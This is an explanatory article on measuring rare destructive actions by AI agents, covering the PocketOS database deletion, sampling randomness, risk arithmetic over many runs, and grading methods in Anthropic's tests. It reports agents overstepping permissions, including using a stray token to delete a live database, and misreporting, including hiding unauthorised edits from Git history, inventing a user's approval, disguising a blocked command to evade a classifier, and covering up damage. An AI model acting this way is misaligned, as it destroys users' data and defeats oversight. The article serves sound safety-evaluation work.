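# Repeated-trial reliability metrics for rare destructive actions by AI agents

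## Agent runs, destructive actions and what a single-run average measures

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by acting on other software, such as by running commands, editing files or changing database records. Developers usually test agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and report the share of tasks completed. Repeated-trial reliability metrics are based on running each task of this kind many times, because an agent that completes a task on one run may fail on another, and because some failures are rare and do lasting damage.

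PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, suffered one of those failures on 24 April 2026. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the product that customers never see, when it hit a problem with a credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live customer database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. Crane confirmed on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

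Nobody can tell from an incident like this whether the deletion was a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-million event, because the number of similar sessions that ended uneventfully is unknown. Estimating the rate requires repeated runs and a careful definition of what counts as a run.

### Agents, scenarios and runs

An agent works in a loop, which *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) breaks into steps. The software assembles a context for the model from the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and a list of available tools. The model generates text. The software parses that text into an action, and the environment returns an observation, which goes into the context for the next round. An action is a tool call when it is a request that other software can execute, such as a shell command or a web request. The PocketOS deletion took a single tool call, a web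 request containing the operation `volumeDelete`.

Everything around the model that runs this loop is called the scaffold, or, in Anthropic's terminology, the agent harness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of 500 software repair tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with another. A reliability figure therefore applies to a model and scaffold together.

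Whether an action is destructive also depends on the scenario, which is a fixed task, environment and set of permissions that testers can run many times. The permissions are easy to overlook. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. The programming interface also carried out `volumeDelete` at once, although the same deletion through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway then announced the same 48-hour window for both routes in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). If an identical agent had sent the same request a week later, the deletion could have been undone and would have been only a nuisance.

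A run, also called a trial, is one attempt by an agent at one scenario, from instruction to final state. Anthropic distinguishes a run's transcript, which records every message and tool call, from its outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent's message that it has booked a flight is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

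A destructive action is an unauthorised action that deletes, overwrites or disables something of value and is hard or impossible to undo. A run counts as a yes if it contains at least one such action and a no otherwise, so a run with five deletions counts once. To decide, testers generally need both the outcome, which shows the loss, and the transcript, which shows whether anyone had asked for it. Some cases are still arguable. PocketOS got its data back, but only because Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite, and by Abdelwahab's account the deletion had also made the backups look unavailable to the customer. The deletion therefore seems hard to undo, and on that reading the run counts as a yes.

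### Why the same scenario ends differently

Most of the variation that is internal to the agent comes from the way language models write. A model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here T is the temperature, which the developer sets. A procedure called the decoder then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give an invented example of a customer-support agent with four possible next moves. At temperature 1, the agent has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, a 20.2% chance of escalating the case, a 14.2% chance of asking a question and a 1.9% chance of denying the request.

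The rate of a rare action at one temperature is a poor guide to its rate at another. In this example, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 cuts the probability of the most likely move from 87% to 45%, a factor of about two, but raises the probability of the last move, the denial, from roughly 0.08% to 7.9%, a factor of about a hundred. The scores are made up, and a real tool call consists of many tokens preceded by reasoning, but the formula is the real one.

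Small differences also grow, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones and each action changes what the agent observes next. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B tried to fix the same bug in Django, a web framework. The two runs matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first then searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

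Both of those runs used temperature zero, at which the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token, so in principle they should have been identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the discrepancy to the way servers batch requests. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". With slower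 arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

It is less clear how much this rounding noise adds to the risk of a rare action. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it shifts token probabilities appreciably when they are between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligibly when they are close to 0 or 1. Rounding should therefore have almost no direct effect on a deletion that is very unlikely when the agent chooses its next step. An indirect effect seems more plausible. Noise could change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen early in the reasoning, and that choice could lead the run to a point where deletion is the most likely next step.

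Users are another source of variation, and in many benchmarks a second language model plays the customer. In the widely used *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) kept the task and the database's behaviour fixed, so only the sampled messages of the agent and the simulated customer varied. The choice of simulator also changes the result, which is why *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) treats it as part of the measuring apparatus. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) held the agent constant on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and replaced only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

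Seshadri and colleagues also tested the agent with human participants. With those in the United States, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer. Selection probably explains part of that gap, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time. Even so, the agent clearly made different mistakes with people than with simulators.

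The environment also varies, as web pages change, databases update and connections time out. Even cosmetic changes can matter. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) changed how a simulated desktop looked but not how it worked. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three of its runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell by less, a drop that could have been chance, and Kimi 2.5's barely changed.

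The same researchers tried to remove the model's own randomness by combining temperature zero with arithmetic that does not depend on batch size. If the runs had then been identical, each task would have succeeded in all three runs or in none, and the average success rate would have equalled the share of tasks solved in all three. For the model UI-TARS-1.5, the average success rate was 29.0%, but only 20.5% of tasks were solved in all three runs. The remaining variation presumably came from the desktop environment. Temperature zero also does not reliably improve an agent's performance. Two of the three models in this experiment improved and the third got worse, and in tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the success rate of one coding agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

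### Per-run risk and per-scenario risk

Since runs vary, the sensible quantity to ask about is a probability, and there are two that people easily confuse. Per-scenario risk is the probability of a destructive action when one particular scenario is run once. Per-run risk, written p, is the probability that one run, drawn from a stated mix of scenarios, contains a destructive action. If scenario *s* makes up a share wₛ of the mix and has per-scenario risk qₛ, then

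p = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₘqₘ

for a mix of m scenarios. Take 1,000 equally common scenarios and two agents. One agent has a risk of 1 in 10,000 in every scenario. The other is perfectly safe in 999 of them and destroys something one time in ten in the last. Both have a per-run risk of exactly 1 in 10,000. An engineer could do something about the second agent, by finding the bad scenario and withdrawing a permission. Twenty runs of that scenario would expose the problem with a probability of 88%, whereas twenty runs of any scenario with the first agent would turn up a deletion about once in 500 attempts.

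The formula also shows that p is meaningful only for a stated mix of tasks. A tester who fills a benchmark with staging tasks that have stray production credentials will measure a much higher p than ordinary customers would experience, but may measure zero if the benchmark leaves such tasks out.

Destructive actions could still be rare and hard to find if the agent were perfectly deterministic. Every qₛ would be 0 or 1, and p would be the share of the scenario mix in which the agent always does damage. If that share were 1 in 10,000, destructive actions would be just as rare in use, and repeating a scenario would no longer help find them.

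### What the average leaves out

The table below gives invented results for one agent on five scenarios, with four runs of each.

| Scenario | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Change a delivery address | success | success | success | success | 100% |
| B. Refund an order | success | success | success | success | 100% |
| C. Repair a staging login | success | success | deletes live database | success | 75% |
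| D. Export a sales report | success | harmless failure | success | harmless failure | 50% |
| E. Merge two customer lists | harmless failure | harmless failure | harmless failure | harmless failure | 0% |
| **Benchmark score** | **80%** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** | **65%** |

A benchmark that runs each task once produces a single column, so its score would be 80% or 60%, depending on luck. Averaging all four columns gives 65%, a steadier estimate of how often the agent succeeds. Real benchmarks have more tasks, so their scores vary less, but Bjarnason and colleagues found across 60,000 runs that the same agent's highest and lowest single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

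The average is only steadier, though. Any arrangement of 13 successes among the 20 cells gives 65%, so the average does not identify E as the scenario that the agent cannot do. It also does not distinguish D, which fails half the time, from a pair of tasks where one always works and the other never does. That difference matters a lot to someone deciding whether to rely on the agent, and tasks that work only some of the time are common in practice. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of desktop tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten, so about 42% of the tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

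The deletion in scenario C lowers the agent's score by the same amount as a failed report export. Runs 2, 3 and 4 all score 60%, even though the agent deleted a company's live database in one of them. Another agent that solved A, B and C every time and D once would also average 65%, without deleting anything. Counting destructive actions separately gives an estimated per-run risk of 1 in 20 for this mix and 1 in 4 for scenario C, though both estimates are very rough with so few runs.

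A run that does damage can even be marked as a pass. If the check for scenario C tested only whether the staging login worked again, run 3 might have counted as a success. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem in τ-bench, which compares the final database with the correct one. An agent can break the shop's policy by processing a return without the customer's confirmation and still receive full marks.

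Evaluators still need to measure two separate things about an agent: how consistently it behaves when it repeats a task, and how likely its rarest bad actions are. All-of-k success, the probability that k runs of a task all succeed, is meant to measure consistency. The rarest bad actions may not occur at all in 20 runs, or even in 2,000.

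## How a small risk per run adds up over millions of runs

An agent that destroys something once in 10,000 runs on average has an 82% chance of getting through a 2,000-run test without destroying anything. Even if it gets no worse after release, it will destroy something about 100 times in a million customer runs.

### Expected events and the chance of at least one

Suppose an agent with per-run risk p carries out N runs in deployment over some period. N is its exposure. Each run adds p to the expected number of runs with a destructive action, so

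expected events = Np

This holds even if the runs influence one another, because expected values add up whether or not events are independent. The chance of at least one event does depend on independence. One run passes without a destructive action with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs all do so with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Therefore

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

The approximation is very close when p is small. It depends only on the product Np, so a tenfold increase in runs cancels a tenfold cut in the risk per run. The table gives the expected number of events and, in brackets, the chance of at least one.

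| Per-run risk | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 | N = 1 million | N = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 (>99.9%) | 100 (>99.9%) | 1,000 (>99.9%) | 10,000 (>99.9%) | 100,000 (>99.9%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 (63%) | 10 (>99.9%) | 100 (>99.9%) | 1,000 (>99.9%) | 10,000 (>99.9%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 (9.5%) | 1 (63%) | 10 (>99.9%) | 100 (>99.9%) | 1,000 (>99.9%) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 (1%) | 0.1 (9.5%) | 1 (63%) | 10 (>99.9%) | 100 (>99.9%) |
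| 1 in 1 million | 0.001 (0.1%) | 0.01 (1%) | 0.1 (9.5%) | 1 (63%) | 10 (>99.9%) |

The chance of at least one harmful output is easy to confuse with the expected number of harmful outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. A footnote treats the chance of at least one harmful output per day as roughly equal to the expected number, which is 1. That approximation works only when the expected number, Np, is well below 1. Here the chance is 63%. About 37% of days would have no harmful output, but 26% would have two or more, which keeps the average at one a day.

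### How many runs deployed agents carry out

Most public figures are counts of users or finished work, so they give only a rough estimate of N. The largest figures are for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), citing the code-hosting company GitHub's annual *Octoverse* report (2026), says that agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. If each pull request stood for a single run, a per-run risk of one in a million would mean 110 destructive actions a month. There could be more runs than that, since a pull request may take several attempts and plenty of agent work never becomes one. But many of these agents probably had no access to anything they could have permanently destroyed.

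Amplifying, which tracks pull requests that carry an agent's mark, reports about 90,000 per weekday from Anthropic's Claude Code and an estimated 28,000 from OpenAI's Codex. The Claude Code figure comes to about 33 million a year. This is presumably a small part of the product's use, because GitHub's total for all agents works out to 3.7 million a day and generally includes private repositories.

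User numbers suggest a larger N. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users in early June. By late August the figure was 20 million, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). At one run per user per week, 20 million users would make about a billion runs a year. Even a single company's internal use can reach the right-hand columns of the table. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding-agent runs in five months.

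Counting sessions instead of runs would make N too small. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex. A session contained 9.2 separate requests on average, although the median was one. Each request goes from an instruction to a final answer, so it matches a run more closely than a session does.

### Compounding over the steps of one run

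The same arithmetic works inside a run. Let sⱼ be the probability that step j is destructive, given that no earlier step was. For a run of n steps,

p = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

If every step carries the same small risk s, the probability of at least one destructive action in n steps is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, or roughly ns when ns is small. The steps need not be independent, because sⱼ, the risk at step j, is conditional on what happened in earlier steps.

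The next table combines the lengths that Zhu and colleagues measured with an invented risk of 1 in 100,000 per tool call.

| Length of work | Tool calls | Chance of a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| Median request | 2 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Request at the 99th percentile | 113 | 1 in 890 |
| Median session | 25 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Session at the 99th percentile | 1,438 | 1 in 70 |

A few very long sessions account for much of the exposure. Sessions averaged 101 tool calls, four times the median. Based on the figures above, the longest 1% of sessions made up at least 14% of all calls.

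Assuming a constant risk per call is crude, because a call that only reads a file cannot delete it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls by the company's business customers' agents and classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible, a category that included actions such as emailing a customer. The risk compounds with the number of opportunities to destroy something, and session length is only a proxy for that number. A long session spent reading code may well be safer than a short one spent on database maintenance.

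### What a single-run average understates

Running each scenario once gives an unbiased estimate of the per-run risk, p, if the scenarios are drawn at random from real use. Suppose a tester runs 500 such scenarios once each and divides the number of destructive runs by 500. On average the result equals p, but a single test can be far off. If p is 1 in 10,000, about 95% of such tests will find no destructive runs and give a rate of zero. Nearly all the others will find one and give a rate of 1 in 500, which is twenty times too high.

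Most people who look at a benchmark will see zero destructive actions, which does not mean the risk is zero. By a rule of thumb called the rule of three, zero destructive actions in 500 runs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of about 3 in 500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 6,000 destructive actions.

Angell and colleagues show that testing a model once per request can miss harmful answers that appear over many attempts. They put 313 harmful requests to five chat models, first taking one answer per request and then sampling 10,000. With one answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%, a difference that the single answers did not reveal. The single answers used temperature zero and the repeated ones temperature 1, so repetition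 may not explain the whole increase. The tests also covered only chat answers, without tools.

A deployment's total risk grows with the number of runs, so even a perfect estimate of p, the risk per run, understates it. An agent that averages 100 destructive actions per million runs is safe in 99.99% of runs, which makes it sound reliable. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) separates this effect of scale from any mismatch between test queries and real ones. Test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries and deployed models process billions, so a test can miss a failure even when both sets of queries come from the same distribution. The paper's formula for aggregate risk also allows each query its own probability instead of using a single p.

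A mismatch between benchmark runs and real runs biases the estimate. Suppose that in 1% of real runs the agent can find a stray production credential, and that one in 100 of those runs ends in a deletion. Those runs add 1 in 10,000 to p, the risk per run. A benchmark without such scenarios will miss that contribution, however many times the tester repeats the others. Benchmark tasks that are shorter than real ones could also lead to an underestimate. If the risk per tool call is constant, a benchmark averaging two calls per run would understate the risk about fivefold for the developers in Zhu and colleagues' logs, whose requests averaged 10.8 calls.

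### Shared flaws and bursts

Copies of an agent run on the same model and usually the same scaffold, so they share the same flaws. A single version can account for most use. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 made up 63% of the Claude model mix. Users can also spread flaws through skills, which are reusable instructions that people can share. A careless line in a popular skill would end up in many runs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that 26.6% of Codex users had used skills. Agents that run on different models can also share a risk through an outside service. Before Railway changed its programming interface, any agent with the necessary access could have triggered the same immediate deletion as in the PocketOS case.

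Destructive actions are therefore likely to come in bursts after a new release or a change to a tool. Exposure can jump at the same time. For example, use of OpenAI's agents grew 2.5-fold in the week GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, according to 董's report for a Chinese financial news site, *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*.

Bursts leave the expected number of events at N times the average p, but they change the spread. When events are rare and independent and p stays constant, the number K in a period follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = Np:

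P(K = k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

The variance of this distribution equals its mean. If p itself varies from one period to the next, around an average p̄, the variance becomes

Var(K) ≈ Np̄ + N² Var(p)

The N² term is negligible in a small test. Over millions of runs it can be much larger than the other.

Suppose two agents each carry out a million runs a month and average 10 destructive actions a month. The steady agent has the same per-run risk every month. The bursty agent has a lower risk in nine months out of ten, but in the remaining month a flaw shared across its runs makes it far more dangerous.

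| | Steady agent | Bursty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Per-run risk | 10 in a million | 1 in a million in nine months of ten, 91 in a million in the other |
| Average events per month | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 27.2 |
| Chance of a month with none | 0.005% | 33% |
| Chance of a month with 20 or more | 0.3% | 10% |

The Poisson formula underestimates how often the bursty agent has very quiet months and very bad ones. It gives almost no chance of a month without incidents, though one month in three has none, and effectively no chance of a month with 90, which is a typical bad month. A company that had staffed its recovery team for 10 incidents, or perhaps 20, would be overwhelmed by 90.

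A trial period can also make an agent look safer than it is. If flaws occur independently from month to month, a three-month trial of the bursty agent has a 73% chance of missing the bad months altogether, and the operator would then estimate the risk at about a tenth of its long-run average. More runs of the current version would not correct this estimate, since they measure only the current p. However, a burst caused by a shared flaw is easier to stop than ten unrelated deletions a month, because it is easy to notice and the developer can end it for everyone by withdrawing the release.

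### Safeguards between an action and a loss

A reasonable objection to all these numbers is that they count actions, and what people care about is loss. A user may have to approve the command, a sandbox (an isolated environment) may keep it away from anything valuable, and a backup may restore whatever it deletes. The calculation then has to start with attempts. Let a be the probability that a run contains an attempt, meaning a command that would be destructive if nothing stopped it or undid it. Then

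loss per run = a × h × c × b

where h is the probability that approval fails to stop the attempt, c is the probability that the sandbox then fails to contain it, and b is the probability that no usable backup exists after both have failed.

Good safeguards make the product of these probabilities very small. Suppose the agent attempts a destructive action in 1 of every 10,000 runs (a), approval and the sandbox each fail one time in ten, and backups fail one time in a hundred. A million runs would then produce 100 attempts but only 0.01 expected losses. If this calculation were complete, an operator could accept an agent that looked alarming in tests.

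But h, c and b are conditional probabilities, and multiplying separately measured failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose 1% of attempts occur in badly configured projects, where approval is switched off, the agent holds a production credential and the backups sit on the volume it can delete. If all three safeguards fail in those projects and work as before elsewhere, expected losses per million runs rise about a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.01. A tester who measured each safeguard separately would find failure rates of 10.9%, 10.9% and 2.0%. Multiplying these would predict 0.024 losses, about a fortieth of the true figure.

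PocketOS came close to this, since one deletion removed both the live database and, as far as the customer could see, its backups. The data survived only because Railway had separate disaster backups.

Anthropic found that 80% of the tool calls in its sample came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. If the other 20% of calls had no protection and carried the same risk as the rest, expected losses would be at least a fifth of attempted destructive actions, however good the safeguards were elsewhere. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Claude classified the calls from limited context and some customers will have had protections it could not see. Agents without safeguards may also tend to be the ones that cannot reach anything valuable.

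Human oversight also seems to decrease where it would be most useful. In the same data, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. New Claude Code users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of active monitoring. Interrupting can help when a task goes wrong slowly, but it would have done little for PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds.

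## Recording destructive actions in tests, and the rates found

Testers must decide whether each recorded run contained a destructive action. With thousands of runs, they leave most of that work to software. A program can compare the final state of the environment with the state the task permitted, or a second language model, called a judge, can read the transcript.

### Comparing final states

Before the run, the tester takes a snapshot of the files, database rows and running jobs, and lists the ones the agent is allowed to change. Afterwards, a program compares the final state with the snapshot and counts every deletion or overwrite of anything not on the list. If the task is to repair a staging login, the list would hold a few staging settings, and the live database would have to match its snapshot row for row. The same changes always produce the same count, whatever explanation the agent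 gives.

The check covers only what is in the snapshot. An agent that deleted a storage volume at an outside provider, as in the PocketOS case, would pass a check of local files. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an earlier version of the model found a way to edit files that it had no permission to edit, then kept the edits out of the change history in Git, the version-control system. A check that compared only the Git histories would have missed these edits, though comparing the files themselves would have revealed them.

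A fixed list also cannot account for a user approving a deletion during the run, so the program would wrongly count that run as destructive. The final state does not show a deletion attempt that a safeguard blocked.

### Having a model read the transcript

A judge can detect blocked attempts and check whether the user approved them, but only from what the transcript contains. If the agent runs an existing cleanup script, the transcript may show the script's name but not what it removed. Damage to other people's work is also easy to miss. When a researcher asked an earlier version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation, it ended all similar evaluations on the server, including other people's. A judge might have flagged the command as too broad, but only the state of the server would have shown how much was lost.

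An agent can also fake the user's permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a destructive operation that required the user's explicit approval. Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation that began "Bypass limit for deletes please" and attributed it to the user, who had never written it. A judge that read only the agent's commands, or a program that checked for a recorded approval, would have treated the deletion as approved. The judge needs the user's own messages to detect the false quotation.

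Testers should use both methods if they have the resources. In many tests this isn't possible, because a language model generates the tool results and there is no real database to compare.

### Attempts, completed actions and disclosure

Testers have to choose whether to count attempted or completed destructive actions. Attempts reflect the agent's own behavior, whereas completed actions also depend on its safeguards. In several of the Fable 5.1 incidents, the agent issued a command that it should not have, and auto mode, a setting in which a classifier checks the agent's actions, blocked it. A comparison of final states would have missed these attempts, so an operator relying on it would not have known the risk of running the same agent without auto mode.

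Counting attempts instead of completed actions can change a rate enormously. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a judge to look for cheating, such as searching for hidden test answers. The judge flagged attempts in roughly 20% of episodes but found cheating that earned a reward in only about 0.06%. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of tasks, and cheating is different from deletion, but the gap is more than three hundredfold, so a tester should report both counts. For attempts, the tester should count runs with at least one attempt instead of individual attempts, because a blocked agent may try again. For example, one earlier version of Mythos Preview acknowledged that a block was appropriate and then disguised the command to get past it.

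Disclosure matters because people may be able to repair the damage only if they learn of it in time. Railway customers, for example, have 48 hours to undo a deletion. In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos Preview, one model probed another in simulated scenarios, and a judge scored each investigation for reckless tool use and deception. High scores on both indicated destructive actions that the agent had not fully disclosed. Anthropic found no such cases in the final model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the system card, reports several for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and for earlier versions of Mythos Preview.

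In real internal use, Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by those earlier versions in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. The true rate could be higher, because this figure includes only detected cover-ups and successful ones are the hardest to detect.

### Why detector error dominates when events are rare

A detector, whether a program or a judge, makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of destructive runs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless runs that it leaves alone. If the true per-run risk is p, the share of all runs that it flags is

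apparent rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false ones. When p is small, almost every run is harmless, so even a tiny false-flag rate can produce many false flags.

If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a million runs contain 100 destructive ones. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, which would be very good, flags 90 of them, along with about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless runs. About 92% of these 1,090 flags are false, and the apparent rate is 0.109%, eleven times the true rate.

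The same judge would be perfectly adequate for commoner events, as the next table shows.

| True per-run risk | Apparent rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.00% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.19% | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.109% | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.101% | 99% |
| None | 0.100% | 100% |

When the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, the apparent rate mostly reflects the judge's errors. If an agent's true rate fell tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, its apparent rate would fall by only 7%.

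OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. For example, it estimates that a grader would mark 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's chat responses as harassment. A grader with a specificity of 99.99% would flag 10 in every 100,000 responses even if none of them were harassment.

In principle, a tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for p:

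p = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The specificity has to be known extremely precisely. Suppose the tester in the example believes it is 99.95% when it is 99.9%. The corrected estimate is then 6.6 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the tester errs by the same amount in the other direction, the estimate is negative. Measuring specificity closely enough would require checking roughly a million harmless runs by hand, and a tester with the capacity to do that would not need the judge.

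### Reviewing the flags and auditing the rest

Having people review every flag takes much less work. At five minutes each, 1,090 flags take about 91 hours. If the reviewers are right, only the 90 real cases remain, so the judge's poor precision adds review time but no longer distorts the result.

Review does nothing about the 10 destructive runs that the judge missed. To look for those, testers audit a random sample of the unflagged runs. If C is the number of confirmed flags, U the number of unflagged runs, and an audit of *a* runs finds *m* that the judge missed, then

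estimated destructive runs = C + U × m/a

This estimate varies widely when the audit is small. In the example, an audit of 1,000 unflagged runs has only about a 1% chance of including one of the 10 misses. If it includes one, the estimate rises from 90 to about 1,090. If it finds none, the rule of three still allows a miss rate as high as 3 in 1,000, or about 3,000 missed runs in the million. An audit of this size can therefore reveal that a judge misses a common kind of damage, but it cannot show that the judge misses only a few cases.

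Testers can get a tighter bound by auditing the runs where misses are most likely. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged runs contain a command capable of deleting or overwriting something valuable. If the tester draws the 1,000 runs from that group and finds no misses, the same rule gives an upper bound of about 60 misses in the group. That bound covers all the unflagged runs only if the others are harmless, and the cleanup script with the innocent name is a reason to check some of those too. Testers can also measure the judge's sensitivity by giving it transcripts with known deletions, though only for kinds of deletion that someone has thought of.

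### Anthropic's simulated production test

Anthropic built a test for Mythos Preview around situations that could lead an agent to take destructive actions. The agent is partway through a task that is hard to complete without side effects, and it has to finish under time pressure with no human to ask. It fails if it takes an unauthorised destructive action. It also fails, as "ineffective", if it gives up before looking properly for a safe solution, so an agent can't get a perfect score by doing nothing.

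*Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives total failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of cases and ineffective in a further 0.5%, so most of its failures were excessive caution. The destructive rates of the two older models can be no higher than their totals, and the improvement in destructive actions alone could be larger or smaller than the thirtyfold drop in total failures from 25.0% to 0.8%.

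Anthropic's description of the test doesn't give the number of runs or the grader's error rate. Both matter more as the agent improves. A grader that wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless runs as destructive would hardly affect a measured rate of 25%, but would account for a third of a measured rate of 0.3%.

The test also has no real servers. Claude Opus 4.6 generates the tool results instead, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a collection of summaries of its safety tests. In about 9% of transcripts, the later model Claude Opus 4.7 said it was being evaluated, mostly because it noticed inconsistencies in those results. The figure was roughly 1% for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. If agents behave perfectly when they suspect a test and normally otherwise, removing that 9% of runs would raise the measured rate by only about a tenth. Agents that suspect a test without mentioning it are a larger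 worry, because the transcripts don't show how many there are.

### Replaying real sessions from just before the damage

A second test of Mythos Preview used real incidents. Anthropic searched its staff's Claude Code transcripts for sessions in which an agent had deleted files, killed jobs or forced changes through Git without explicit permission. It cut each transcript off just before the destructive step, had a model generate the next action, and asked a judge whether that action was destructive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports destructive-action rates of 18–25% for Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Opus 4.6.

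These rates are high because of how Anthropic chose the starting points. Let q be the chance of a destructive action at a given point in a session. A point enters the collection only if the action happened there, so points with a large q are overrepresented. If the same model then tries again from the collected points, its expected rate is

resampled rate = (average of q²) / (average of q)

Suppose an agent passes through 10,000 points. It has a 50% chance of destroying something at 100 of them and a 0.1% chance at the other 9,900. It will do damage about 60 times, a rate of 0.6%. About 50 of the 60 collected transcripts will come from the dangerous points, so the resampled rate will be 42%.

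A second agent could be equally dangerous overall, but at a different 100 points. Resampled from the first agent's transcripts, it would score about 0.2% and look much safer. Real models presumably share many of their weak points, so the bias should be milder, but Anthropic found that models are more destructive when they continue their own transcripts. It therefore used transcripts from both models. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets, which is good evidence that it was the safer model at such points, but the size of the gap depended heavily on whose transcripts Anthropic used.

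Anthropic also observes that the rates stayed below 50% even though every transcript had originally led to damage, and takes this as a sign that destructive behaviour is abnormal. The result does suggest that the damage was often not the most likely next step, but it gives little information about how often agents reach such points, since a 42% resampled rate is compatible with an overall rate of 0.6% or 42%.

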